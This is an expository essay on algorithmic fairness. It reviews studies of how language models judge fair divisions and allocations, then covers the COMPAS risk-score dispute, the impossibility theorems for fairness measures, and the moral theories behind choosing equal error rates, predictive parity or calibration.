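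Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach make a good case that two people with the same risk may not have the same claim. It is less clear what the lender should do about it, because a lenient loan could leave the single mother worse off if she then defaults. They also accept that changing laws and institutions may often be better than adjusting an algorithm. Their claim that only humans can make the necessary judgements is weaker still, because they support it by describing systems that predict one outcome and choose from a fixed list of actions. A language model can read the single mother's explanation of the gaps in her career, compare her with the fourth applicant, and suggest an option that wasn't on the list, though experiments are needed to find out whether it does this well.

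### How language models divide things

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a story about four pirates who find ten items of treasure. In one version, you are a pirate who values the whole treasure at $236, and you receive a trophy and a jacket that are worth $73 to you. You are asked whether you find your share acceptable. It meets a standard called proportionality because it is worth more than $59, a quarter of the total. But if another pirate got the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, which are worth $101 to you, you would prefer that share to your own, and the division would fail a stricter standard called envy-freeness.

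The researchers had answers from 150 people, who had each judged ten divisions, and gave seven models the same sequences of questions. The models matched the individual person's answer between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, matched 61% of the time, less than the much smaller Phi-4. The models matched people most often when the share was very small or very large, which is also where people agree most with one another.

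Most of the models were stricter than people. They usually accepted envy-free divisions but rejected many that met only a weaker standard, which people accepted about half the time. When goods can't be split, a perfectly fair division often doesn't exist, so Han and colleagues warn that a model this strict may reject a share that the person it represents would have taken.

The form of the question mattered a great deal. People found their share acceptable 73% of the time when asked directly, but only 31% chose to keep it when offered a swap. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 25% to 46%, while GPT-5.6-Terra's hardly changed, from 30% to 26%. Replacing the word "acceptable" with "fair" made the models approve fewer shares, though the effect was smaller for the more advanced ones. Turning the pirates into siblings or refugees made little difference. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the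 three models whose written reasoning was examined often compared it with a quarter of the total or with what the others had. When offered a swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

A designer who uses a language model to avoid choosing a formula may still set a standard without noticing, through how they word the question.

An earlier study, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), found a similar effect when models divided goods among other people. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, problems that people had solved in a 2007 experiment. In one problem, a single division satisfied everyone exactly equally. About a third of the people proposed it, but GPT-4o did so only once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. When the researchers offered a short menu of divisions,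 GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Claude also shifted towards equality, while Gemini and Llama almost never chose the equal division.

Part of the explanation may be that equal divisions are hard to find. The models tended to give each good in turn to whoever valued it most, and they made mistakes comparing numbers. Newer models calculate much better, so they may not have this problem. The order in which the researchers listed the people and goods also affected the answers, although the order has nothing to do with fairness.

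### Whether models pause when they should

The pirate problems leave out need, merit and past disadvantage, so they can't show whether a model would distinguish the single mother from the fourth borrower. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this by asking nine models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney. When the patients differed only in age or in how much they drank, the models generally agreed with most people. When the patients differed in several ways, some models chose on the basis of one difference alone. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People also generally favoured younger patients, but might choose an older one if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious illness.

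Dickerson and colleagues also gave people and models the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did. When the researchers replaced the coin with other ways of not choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", the models still nearly always picked a patient. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach recommend pausing to inquire, and this is evidence against relying on such models to do so. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the experiment didn't test what they would have done with more information.

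Training on human decisions helped only partly. After the researchers trained four small models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, the models chose the coin much more often, but more than 60% of these undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice.

An official also needs to know whether a model would give the same answer again. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used the records of households seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis. They asked models which of two households should have priority, and built a ranking from many such comparisons. The rankings differed from one run to the next, from one model to another, and from the official vulnerability scores. Those scores weren't very good at predicting caseworkers' decisions, and the models' rankings were worse. In a simpler test with ten pairs of households, however, the models' choices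 resembled those of members of the public.

A model can also contradict itself within one run, by preferring household A to B, B to C, and C to A. The same group counted such circles in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) and scored each model as 1 − T/Tmax, where T is the number of circles and Tmax the largest number possible. Ten households can produce at most 40 circles, so a model that produced 10 would score 0.75. Llama had the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. When households are in a circle, their places in the ranking depend on how the software happens to break it. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a perfectly consistent model could still be biased.

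Some circular judgments may arise because researchers require the judge to choose. A judge might pick Claire over Bridget, then later pick Bridget over a version of Claire with a higher test score. Claire with the higher score also beats Claire without it, so the three choices form a circle. The judge's only mistake may have been to choose when neither applicant had the stronger claim.

These experiments show that a model's ability to discuss reasons is not enough to make its verdicts dependable, though they don't prove that only a human can judge which people are alike. A lender who wanted to use a model would have to test it on the kind of case it will face, with different wordings and repeated runs, and check whether it requests missing information.

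### Discovering justice or agreeing on it

Most of these studies compare models with people, but a disagreement between them doesn't show which is wrong. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think that officials' biases are more likely to support existing injustice than to oppose it. If they are right, a model that matched the officials perfectly would be a bad one. People's agreement might make a standard right, or it might only be evidence that the standard is right. That question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Dwork and colleagues lean towards treating agreement as evidence when they call society's agreement an approximation to the truth.

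Moral realists hold that facts about justice don't depend on what anyone thinks or agrees to. If they are right, the question of whether the single mother and the fourth borrower have equal claims had an answer before any lender asked it. A machine might discover that answer before people do, just as one person can see that a practice is wrong while everyone around them accepts it.

We would then have to recognise that the machine was right. Nobody can check a verdict about two borrowers the way people can check a mathematical proof they could never have found. Getting the clear cases right would not be enough to show that a machine had better moral insight than ours. The models in the kidney study mostly agreed with people where nearly everyone agreed, and often departed from the majority where people were divided. A judge with better insight would do this, but so would a judge with different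 priorities. The models can't all have better insight, because a rule of always choosing the younger patient conflicts with a rule of always choosing the lighter drinker. A machine would be more convincing if it pointed out a fact that people had overlooked and they could then see for themselves why it mattered.

Other philosophers think justice depends on agreement. On one version, a standard is just if the people it affects would agree to it under suitable conditions. Rawls, for example, asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or place in society. This agreement is hypothetical, so a machine might be able to predict it.

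Models can already predict some human choices. Dickerson and colleagues trained models to predict which patient a particular person would choose, and the accuracy of one, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77%. But a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%, so the improvement didn't require special moral insight. Predicting a quick answer on a form is also much easier than predicting what people would accept after hearing one another's arguments. Predicting the latter requires someone to specify the conditions first, such as whether the people know if they are borrowers or savers, and that choice is itself a moral one. There may also be no definite answer to predict, as with Hart's legislators and the toy car. For example, a group might reach different conclusions depending on who spoke first.

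On another version, only an actual agreement counts. If a machine correctly predicts that your neighbour would lend you his car, you still don't have his permission to take it. Rawls's fair bets likewise had to take place. If justice in lending depends on an agreement that borrowers and lenders haven't made yet, there is no standard for the machine to know, although it could predict what the standard will be. More data and intelligence would improve the prediction but wouldn't put the standard into force. The prediction could still show which proposals are worth putting to people.

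Actual agreements have problems too. Many of the people a lending rule will affect haven't applied for a loan yet and may not know that they will. The worst-off people may accept bad terms because their alternatives are worse, so an agreement can reflect the same injustice that made them risky borrowers. Anyone who relies on actual agreements therefore needs a standard for when an agreement is fair enough to count, and that standard has to come at least partly from outside the agreement.

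None of these positions removes Fleisher's worry about incommensurable values. Fleisher points out that people can face choices between incommensurable values even among their own preferences, whether or not independent moral facts exist. A group trying to agree about Bridget and Claire may be as undecided as the committee was.

### Taking a machine's word for it

Suppose a machine did know what justice requires, and told a loan officer that the single mother has a stronger claim than the fourth borrower. If the officer believed this on the machine's word, she would be relying on moral testimony, and she would be right without understanding why.

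That might be enough. We follow a doctor's advice without understanding the chemistry, and the single mother needs the right decision more than an officer with moral insight. An officer who insisted on her own less reliable judgement would be putting thinking for herself ahead of the applicant's interests.

But an officer who understood the reason could apply it to other cases. She would see that it also covers a man who left work to look after his disabled brother, and that it wouldn't cover the single mother if she had turned down a free nursery place next door. Without that understanding, she has to ask the machine about each case. And if the answer depends on whether she writes "fair" or "acceptable", she needs to know something about fairness to decide which answer to trust.

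Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would still call her negligent if she accepted the verdict only because the machine gave it. She could answer much of their objection by checking whether the machine has been reliable in similar cases, what information it lacked, and whether it compared the right people. She might then have good reason to accept its verdict even if she couldn't have reached it herself.

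Correct testimony could therefore be enough to decide one application well. Writing a standard in advance requires more than that, because whoever writes it has to know how the verdict extends to applicants nobody has described to the machine. A bank could avoid writing the standard by consulting the machine about every application. But its staff would still have to write the question, and in the experiments by Han and colleagues, the question strongly influenced which standard the models applied.

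## How measures of fairness conflict

A designer who has decided which values count still has to choose a fairness measure that expresses them. The choice matters because a system that does well on one sensible measure may not do well on others. A 2016 dispute about a program used by courts in Florida showed this conflict, and researchers soon proved that other programs would face it too.

### The dispute over COMPAS

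COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). It bases the score on answers to a questionnaire and doesn't use race. Broward County, Florida, bought it from the company Northpointe and used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with criminal records. Its reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, and counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the program had flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white ones. It had failed to flag 48% of the white defendants who reoffended, compared with 28% of the Black ones.

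Northpointe replied that these were the wrong figures to look at, because a judge sees a defendant's score but doesn't know who will reoffend. About 60% of flagged defendants reoffended in each group, so a flag meant much the same whatever the defendant's race. The company called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica stood by its findings and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and still be biased from a defendant's.

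The error rates still differed by race when ProPublica raised its cut-off for a flag, which some critics thought was too low. When its reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, the program had wrongly flagged 16% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 5% of white ones. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that the gap narrowed but remained large after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

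According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's data mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this lowers the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, but it hardly changes the error rates that ProPublica criticized.

### Two ways of dividing the same numbers

Both sides were using the same counts, which ProPublica published:

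| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who reoffended | 1,369 true positives (TP) | 532 false negatives (FN) |
| Black defendants who did not | 805 false positives (FP) | 990 true negatives (TN) |
| White defendants who reoffended | 505 (TP) | 461 (FN) |
| White defendants who did not | 349 (FP) | 1,139 (TN) |

The common measures are fractions of these counts. In the formulas below, N is the number of people in the group.

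| Measure | Formula | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN)/N | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP)/N | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP/(FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN/(FN + TP) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP/(TP + FP) | 63% | 59% |
| False positive share | FP/N | 22% | 14% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they started from different groups of defendants. ProPublica measured how many of those who did not reoffend had been flagged by the program, and Northpointe measured how many of those flagged reoffended.

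The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who turn out not to have the trait, which is 1 − PPV. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as this second measure. By that definition, the rate would be 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white ones, and the disparity ProPublica reported would not appear. ProPublica made a similar slip in its reply to Northpointe, where it wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified. In fact, the program had flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend.

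Each measure becomes a condition of fairness when someone requires it to be equal across groups. Statistical parity requires the program to flag the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values.

Calibration within groups needs more than one two-by-two table, because it concerns every score a system can give. It requires that, among the people in a group who receive a risk score of s, the share who have the outcome is s:

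P(outcome | score = s, group) = s

In a calibrated system, 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 reoffend. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so Chouldechova tested a weaker condition, that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. COMPAS roughly met it. Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity, because the people flagged in one group may score further above the cut-off, and so reoffend at a higher rate, than those flagged in the other. But COMPAS's predictive values were also roughly equal across the two groups at the disputed cut-offs.

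### Why the false positive rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the base rate, PPV and FNR of a group together determine its false positive rate. The derivation takes three steps:

1. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome. The system flags all of them except the share it misses, so TP = (1 − FNR)pN.
2. Since PPV = TP/(TP + FP), it follows that FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The other (1 − p)N people do not have the outcome, so FPR = FP/[(1 − p)N].

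Putting the first two results into the third cancels N and gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a system has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (TP) | 300 | 120 |
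| Wrongly flagged (FP) | 200 | 80 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The false positive rate is four times as high in group A as in group B. The ratio would be the same with any other shared PPV and FNR, because the only term in the identity that differs between the groups is p/(1 − p), which is 1 for A and ¼ for B. The two rates could be equal only if both were zero, which would mean that every flag was correct or that the system flagged no one.

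A designer who wants equal false positive rates therefore has to let another measure differ between the groups. The designer could keep the PPV at 60% and lower group A's false positive rate to 10%. The system could then flag only 125 people in A, 75 of them correctly, and would miss 85% of those who have the outcome. Chouldechova found that the same change to COMPAS would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%.

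The other option is to let the predictive values differ, for example by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants. Chouldechova thought this might be preferable in some cases. If COMPAS's error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, 70% of flagged Black defendants would have reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. A judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag more seriously when the defendant was Black, which is what Northpointe's preferred measure is supposed to prevent.

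### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to systems that either flag a person or don't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups**, as defined above.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
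- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a system can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people given a 30% chance of an outcome, about 30% have it. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and the third is that the same holds for people who don't have it.

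The proof needs only a little algebra. Let x be the average score of people who do not have the outcome and y the average score of people who do. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people who have the outcome, since a hundred people with a score of 0.3, for example, include thirty who have it. The average score in a group is therefore its base rate:

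(1 − p)x + py = p

This rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)](1 − y), which contains the same ratio as Chouldechova's identity. With a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y. With a base rate of 20%, x must equal a quarter of 1 − y. Both equations can hold only if prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0, so that everyone who has the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two groups give the same equation, and many pairs of x and y satisfy it.

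If groups have equal base rates, a system can meet all three conditions, though it can still fail them. One way to meet them is to give everyone the base rate as their score, but those scores don't distinguish between people.

The theorem holds however the scores are produced, even if a panel of judges estimates the risks by hand, and whether or not the system uses race. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

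### What the theorem leaves open

If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can meet all three conditions exactly, but one measure can still improve without another getting worse. Suppose better information lets the designer of the invented system halve the number of people wrongly flagged in each group, without missing anyone new. The PPV rises from 60% to 75% in both groups, so predictive parity still holds. The false positive rates fall from 40% and 10% to 20% and 5%, which narrows the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points to 15.

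The trade-off between fair and informative predictions is unavoidable only when designers have already done as well as the data allow. Smola and Smola calculated this limit for three datasets, including COMPAS, and compared it with the results of several existing methods for making data fairer. Most of the results fell well short of the limit, so a better method could have made the predictions more informative without making them less fair, or fairer without making them less informative.

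The theorem also doesn't show that fairness is impossible. A ProPublica headline from the time, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, suggests a stronger conclusion than the mathematics supports. At least one of the measures will be unequal, but this is a bias only if fairness requires that measure to be equal. Someone who thinks fairness requires only calibration can accept the theorem and still believe that a perfectly fair score exists.

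### How close the measures can come

Few people would call a court unfair because its false positive rates were 20% for one group and 21% for another. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version of their theorem that allows such small differences. As the permitted differences shrink towards zero, either the groups' base rates must get closer to equal or the system's predictions must get closer to perfect. But a designer needs to know how far base rates can differ, and how inaccurate predictions can be, at a particular tolerance.

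In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues tried to measure how many more outcomes become possible when fairness measures need only be roughly equal across two groups. They divided the possible values of the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value into steps of one percentage point, then counted the combinations that would satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. The count rose from 3,640 when each measure had to be equal across the groups to 199,314 when each could differ by up to ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained even when base rates differed by nearly twenty points. Chouldechova had noticed something similar with COMPAS, where letting the predictive values differ by five points allowed a large range of error rates.

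Bell and colleagues then looked at five real datasets, covering school exams in Ukraine, student performance in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh, and census data from New York. For each combination of outcome and grouping, they searched for a set of people to select that would roughly equalize all three measures. They found such a set for 29 of the 32 combinations. In the Taiwanese data, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found one however many people they selected. For a Ukrainian exam in German, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns, they found none. The size of the gap alone did not determine the result, since they found a set despite a slightly larger gap between racial groups in New York, where the base rates were closer to 50%.

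These results are encouraging but limited, because the search used recorded outcomes. It showed that a suitable set of people existed, but a bank choosing among new applicants doesn't yet know who will default. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that can make such a selection is a further problem. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, made some progress on it with a method that adjusts a model's decisions after training. In their experiments, the method came closer to satisfying statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once, with little loss of performance.

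A tolerance can also make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose the invented system now flags only 75 people in group A and 30 in group B, with the PPV still at 60%. The false positive rates fall to 6% and 1.5%. The difference is less than five points, so the system passes, although an innocent person in group A is still four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which proves further limits on what learning systems can achieve, compares groups by the ratio of their risks instead of the difference, and that ratio has not improved. Whether the ratio or the difference matters more may depend on what happens to the people flagged.

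Measured error rates are also less reliable for small groups. If only twenty people in a group do not have the outcome being predicted, one more false positive raises the group's false positive rate by five percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that checking a measured gap against a fixed tolerance therefore raises false alarms about small groups and misses real differences between large ones. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size and show when there are too few people to draw a conclusion.

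### Adding more measures and more groups

Statistical parity conflicts with the other measures too. The share of a group that a system flags is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If the system misses 40% of those who have the outcome and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, in both groups, it will flag 35% of a group with a base rate of 50% and 20% of a group with a base rate of 20%. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) confirms that statistical parity and equal error rates conflict only when base rates differ. It recommends that societies address the causes of unequal base rates, which would remove the conflict but is not something the system's designer can do.

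Smola and Smola worked out how much inequality a designer has to accept. For a system that flags people, take the gap between the groups in the share flagged, and add the gap in false positive rates or in false negative rates, whichever is larger. The total must be at least

|p_A − p_B| × |1 − FNR − FPR|

where the error rates can be those of either group. The second factor measures how informative the system is, and is zero for a coin toss. In the example it is 0.5 and the base rates differ by 0.3, so the total can't be less than 15 points. The designer can choose whether these points appear as unequal flagging or as unequal errors. The only way to have neither is to use a system that is no better than chance.

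In the broader result that gives *The Pokémon Theorem* its name, Smola and Smola prove that meeting a finite list of fairness criteria never guarantees that a system is fair. If the two groups' data differ in any way, some further criterion will detect the difference, even when the base rates are equal.

The theorem depends on defining a criterion so broadly that it can compare the groups' averages on almost any function of the data. If men and women differ in average height, a criterion that requires equal average height will fail, but nobody needs to regard that as unfair. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness, though it doesn't show that the remaining differences matter morally. They may also be tiny; in the COMPAS data, they were too small to measure after the two most informative criteria.

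The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Hu (2025) that no score can be calibrated for every group people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. If any set of people can count as a group, then the people who score 0.6 and go on to reoffend are a group, and their rate of reoffending is 100%, whereas calibration would require 60%. Designers therefore have to decide which groups matter as well as which measures.

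### Whether the conflict is a moral one

Green and Hu objected in 2018 that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory", as quoted in the encyclopedia. A false positive rate is at best an indirect measure of how a court treats people, and two such measures can conflict without any conflict between moral demands. Chouldechova had already written that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

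*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) extends the objection to the whole method. If reformers may change only the formula, they have to choose among the inequalities that the mathematics allows. Green wants them to start by asking what would change the social conditions that keep some groups under the power of others, and the answer may not be an algorithm. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) similarly criticizes the practice of describing a perfectly just world and then trying to close each gap between it and ours. A just world might well have equal error rates and equal predictive values, but it doesn't follow that a program should imitate one of these features while the injustice that made the base rates unequal continues.

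Chouldechova's own analysis shows how much can depend on things other than the formula. She imagines a court that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the average sentences of Black and white defendants is then

(longest sentence − shortest sentence) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

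The false positive rate of COMPAS is 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. If a flag adds a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If a flag adds a month, they serve about six days longer. The injustice is much smaller in the second case, even though the false positive rates are the same.

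Green and Hu are therefore right that the theorem alone can't show that fairness is impossible. But it still limits anyone who uses predictions to decide how to treat people, even someone who follows Green's advice. Suppose the county stopped detaining flagged defendants and instead offered them drug treatment and help finding work. A Black defendant wrongly flagged would lose little and might gain something. The numbers in the table would not change, though, so the program would still miss 48% of the white defendants who went on to reoffend and 28% of the Black defendants who did. White defendants who needed help would go without it more often, so they, rather than wrongly flagged Black defendants, would have reason to complain.

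## The moral assumptions behind each measure

When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, a designer has to give up at least one of the common fairness measures. The designer can't use the mathematics to decide which one to give up, but might be able to decide based on a view about what people are owed.

### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, try to derive the right measure from a theory of justice. They assume that someone has already said what a just outcome would be, and that the procedure sometimes misses it, as a criminal trial does. Their principle concerns who suffers from the misses. It has three variables:

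- **J**, the justifier, is whatever makes it right for one person to get more than another, such as need or desert.
- **U** is the advantage or disadvantage that the procedure gives a person.
- **G** is the person's socially salient group, such as race or sex, meaning one that affects how people treat each other in many parts of life.

A procedure is fair only if, for any two groups g and g′ and every value j,

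E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′)

where E is the average a person can expect. People who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal expectations of advantage, whatever their group.

Under this principle, bad luck alone doesn't make a procedure unfair. If a court happens to convict more innocent people born on odd dates than on even ones, it does those people an injustice, but Loi and colleagues wouldn't call the procedure unfair, because birth dates have no social importance. They would call it unfair if the court convicted 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, even if the cause were something other than race, as long as its link with race was lasting. They defend this distinction mostly by appealing to intuition. They also present the principle only as a necessary condition for fairness, so a procedure that meets it may be unfair in other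 ways.

### One set of loans judged three ways

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two ethnic groups, and we know how the people it refused would have behaved, which no real bank knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Got a loan and repaid | 72 | 36 |
| Got a loan and defaulted | 8 | 4 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 8 | 24 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 12 | 36 |

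One view is that people deserve a loan if they would repay it. J is then the true outcome Y, which is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who would default. If the advantage is the loan itself, U is the decision D, which is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is just the probability that it is 1, so the principle becomes

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = g) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = g′)

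for both values of y. This is equalized odds, the requirement of equal error rates. The bank fails it, because it lent to 90% of the people in group A who would repay (72 of 80) but only 60% of those in group B (36 of 60). It also lent to 40% of group A's defaulters and 10% of group B's.

Now suppose that the bank's decision is what justifies unequal outcomes, and that the advantage is to repay the loan and avoid default. With J = D and U = Y, the principle becomes

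P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = g′)

The bank's decisions have equal predictive value across groups, for both loans and refusals, because in each group 90% of borrowers repaid and 40% of the people refused would have repaid.

The principle can also produce statistical parity. If nothing about the applicants justifies lending to one before another, J is the same for everyone, and each group should get loans at the same rate. The bank fails this measure too, since it lent to 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

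The choice between equal error rates and equal predictive value therefore depends on what gives an applicant a claim against the bank. If the claim comes from being someone who would repay, group B's reliable applicants can complain that the bank rejects them four times as often as group A's. If it comes from the bank's approval, the bank has in effect told each borrower that she can manage the loan, and everyone who relies on that assurance should face the same risk of default.

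It is hard to believe that a claim to a loan comes only from the bank's approval. Loi and colleagues illustrate equal predictive value with a company that lets amateurs drive racing cars and advises the riskier ones not to. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of warnings, they suppose that the people the company clears to race deserve to survive, and that those who ignore its advice have no comparable claim. They admit choosing this theory to fit the example. A refused borrower hasn't ignored any warning, and if she would have repaid, that does her no good. Insurance is a better case for equal predictive value, because people who pay the same premium can reasonably expect the same cover for their risk.

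Equal error rates can have strange results too. In another of their examples, a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early, all of whom deserve it equally. If Black children are more likely to leave, a system with equal error rates will give cash to white children who are, on average, less likely to leave than the Black children who receive it. Loi and colleagues accept this result because any choice between the two measures has counterintuitive consequences.

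The result also depends on how the designer counts advantage. Suppose a loan is worth twice as much to people in group B, who have no relatives to borrow from. If U is the benefit of the loan, people who would repay can expect 0.9 units in group A and 1.2 in group B, so under the principle the bank is now unfair to group A, a conclusion few people would accept. The designer can avoid it by counting loans instead of benefits, but needs a reason to count that way.

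### People with coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of these measures have no necessary connection with fairness. He imagines that each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads each label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It doesn't use the room assignments, and nobody could make better predictions.

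In Room 1, twelve people each have a coin with a 0.75 chance of landing heads, and eight each have a coin with a 0.125 chance. In Room 2, ten people each have a coin with a 0.6 chance, and ten each have a coin with a 0.4 chance. If everyone flips once and the coins land heads exactly as often as expected, each room gets ten heads and ten tails.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions among people who got tails | 30% | 40% |
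| Wrong predictions among people who got heads | 10% | 40% |
| Heads among people predicted to get heads | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

Equal error rates, equal predictive value and statistical parity all fail, even though the base rates are equal. The program makes more mistakes in Room 2 because the coins there have closer to even odds of landing heads. But the scores are calibrated in both rooms, and would be with any choice of coins. Hedden examines eleven criteria and concludes that calibration within groups is the only one that might be necessary for fairness.

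Loi and colleagues reply that the rooms aren't socially salient, so unequal errors between them may be harmless even though unequal errors between races are unfair. They also ask whether a decision rule favours one group among equally deserving people, whereas Hedden asks whether a prediction is unfair to someone because of their group. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden is right that these criteria aren't necessary for every system, but they might be for some of the most widely used ones.

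Hedden's case refutes the view that unequal error rates are unfair whatever the groups, but it is less effective against the view that they are unfair only when the groups are races. Also, real borrowers don't come with labels stating their chance of repaying, so a bank that makes more mistakes about one group may have failed to collect information that would have helped. Hedden accepts that unequal errors can be evidence of this kind of unfairness.

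Calibration is also easy to satisfy in an unfair way. The bank could give everyone in group A an 80% chance of repaying and everyone in group B a 60% chance, the true group averages. If it then lent only to people with a chance above 70%, it would lend to all of group A and none of group B, even though its scores were perfectly calibrated. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not enough, and suggests that fairness may also require a program to ignore group membership. But he shows that these conditions can conflict. If the coins had no labels, and we knew only that those in one room land heads 10% of the time and those in the other 30%, a calibrated program would have to use the room. He would rather drop the requirement to ignore group membership than drop calibration, but that choice is harder to accept when the groups are races.

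*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration isn't necessary for fairness either. In ordinary hiring, we don't conclude that an employer is unfairly biased just because applicants with the same assessment have different chances of success in different groups, and it is hard to see why we should judge a program differently.

### Unequal errors as evidence of unequal care

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness depends on whether a decision-maker cares as much about one group as another. They treat the ratio between types of error as evidence of this. A court that wants to avoid releasing dangerous people will accept more wrongful flags. If it accepts many more wrongful flags per missed reoffender among Black defendants than among other defendants, it may care less about innocent Black defendants. Hedden notes that the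 legal scholar Deborah Hellman also treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness.

The COMPAS figures seem to fit this suspicion, since the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and only about half of it for white defendants. But this ratio depends on how many people are near the cut-off as well as on how the decision-maker weighs the two errors. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in Room 1 and 1 in Room 2, even though the program treats the two rooms alike.

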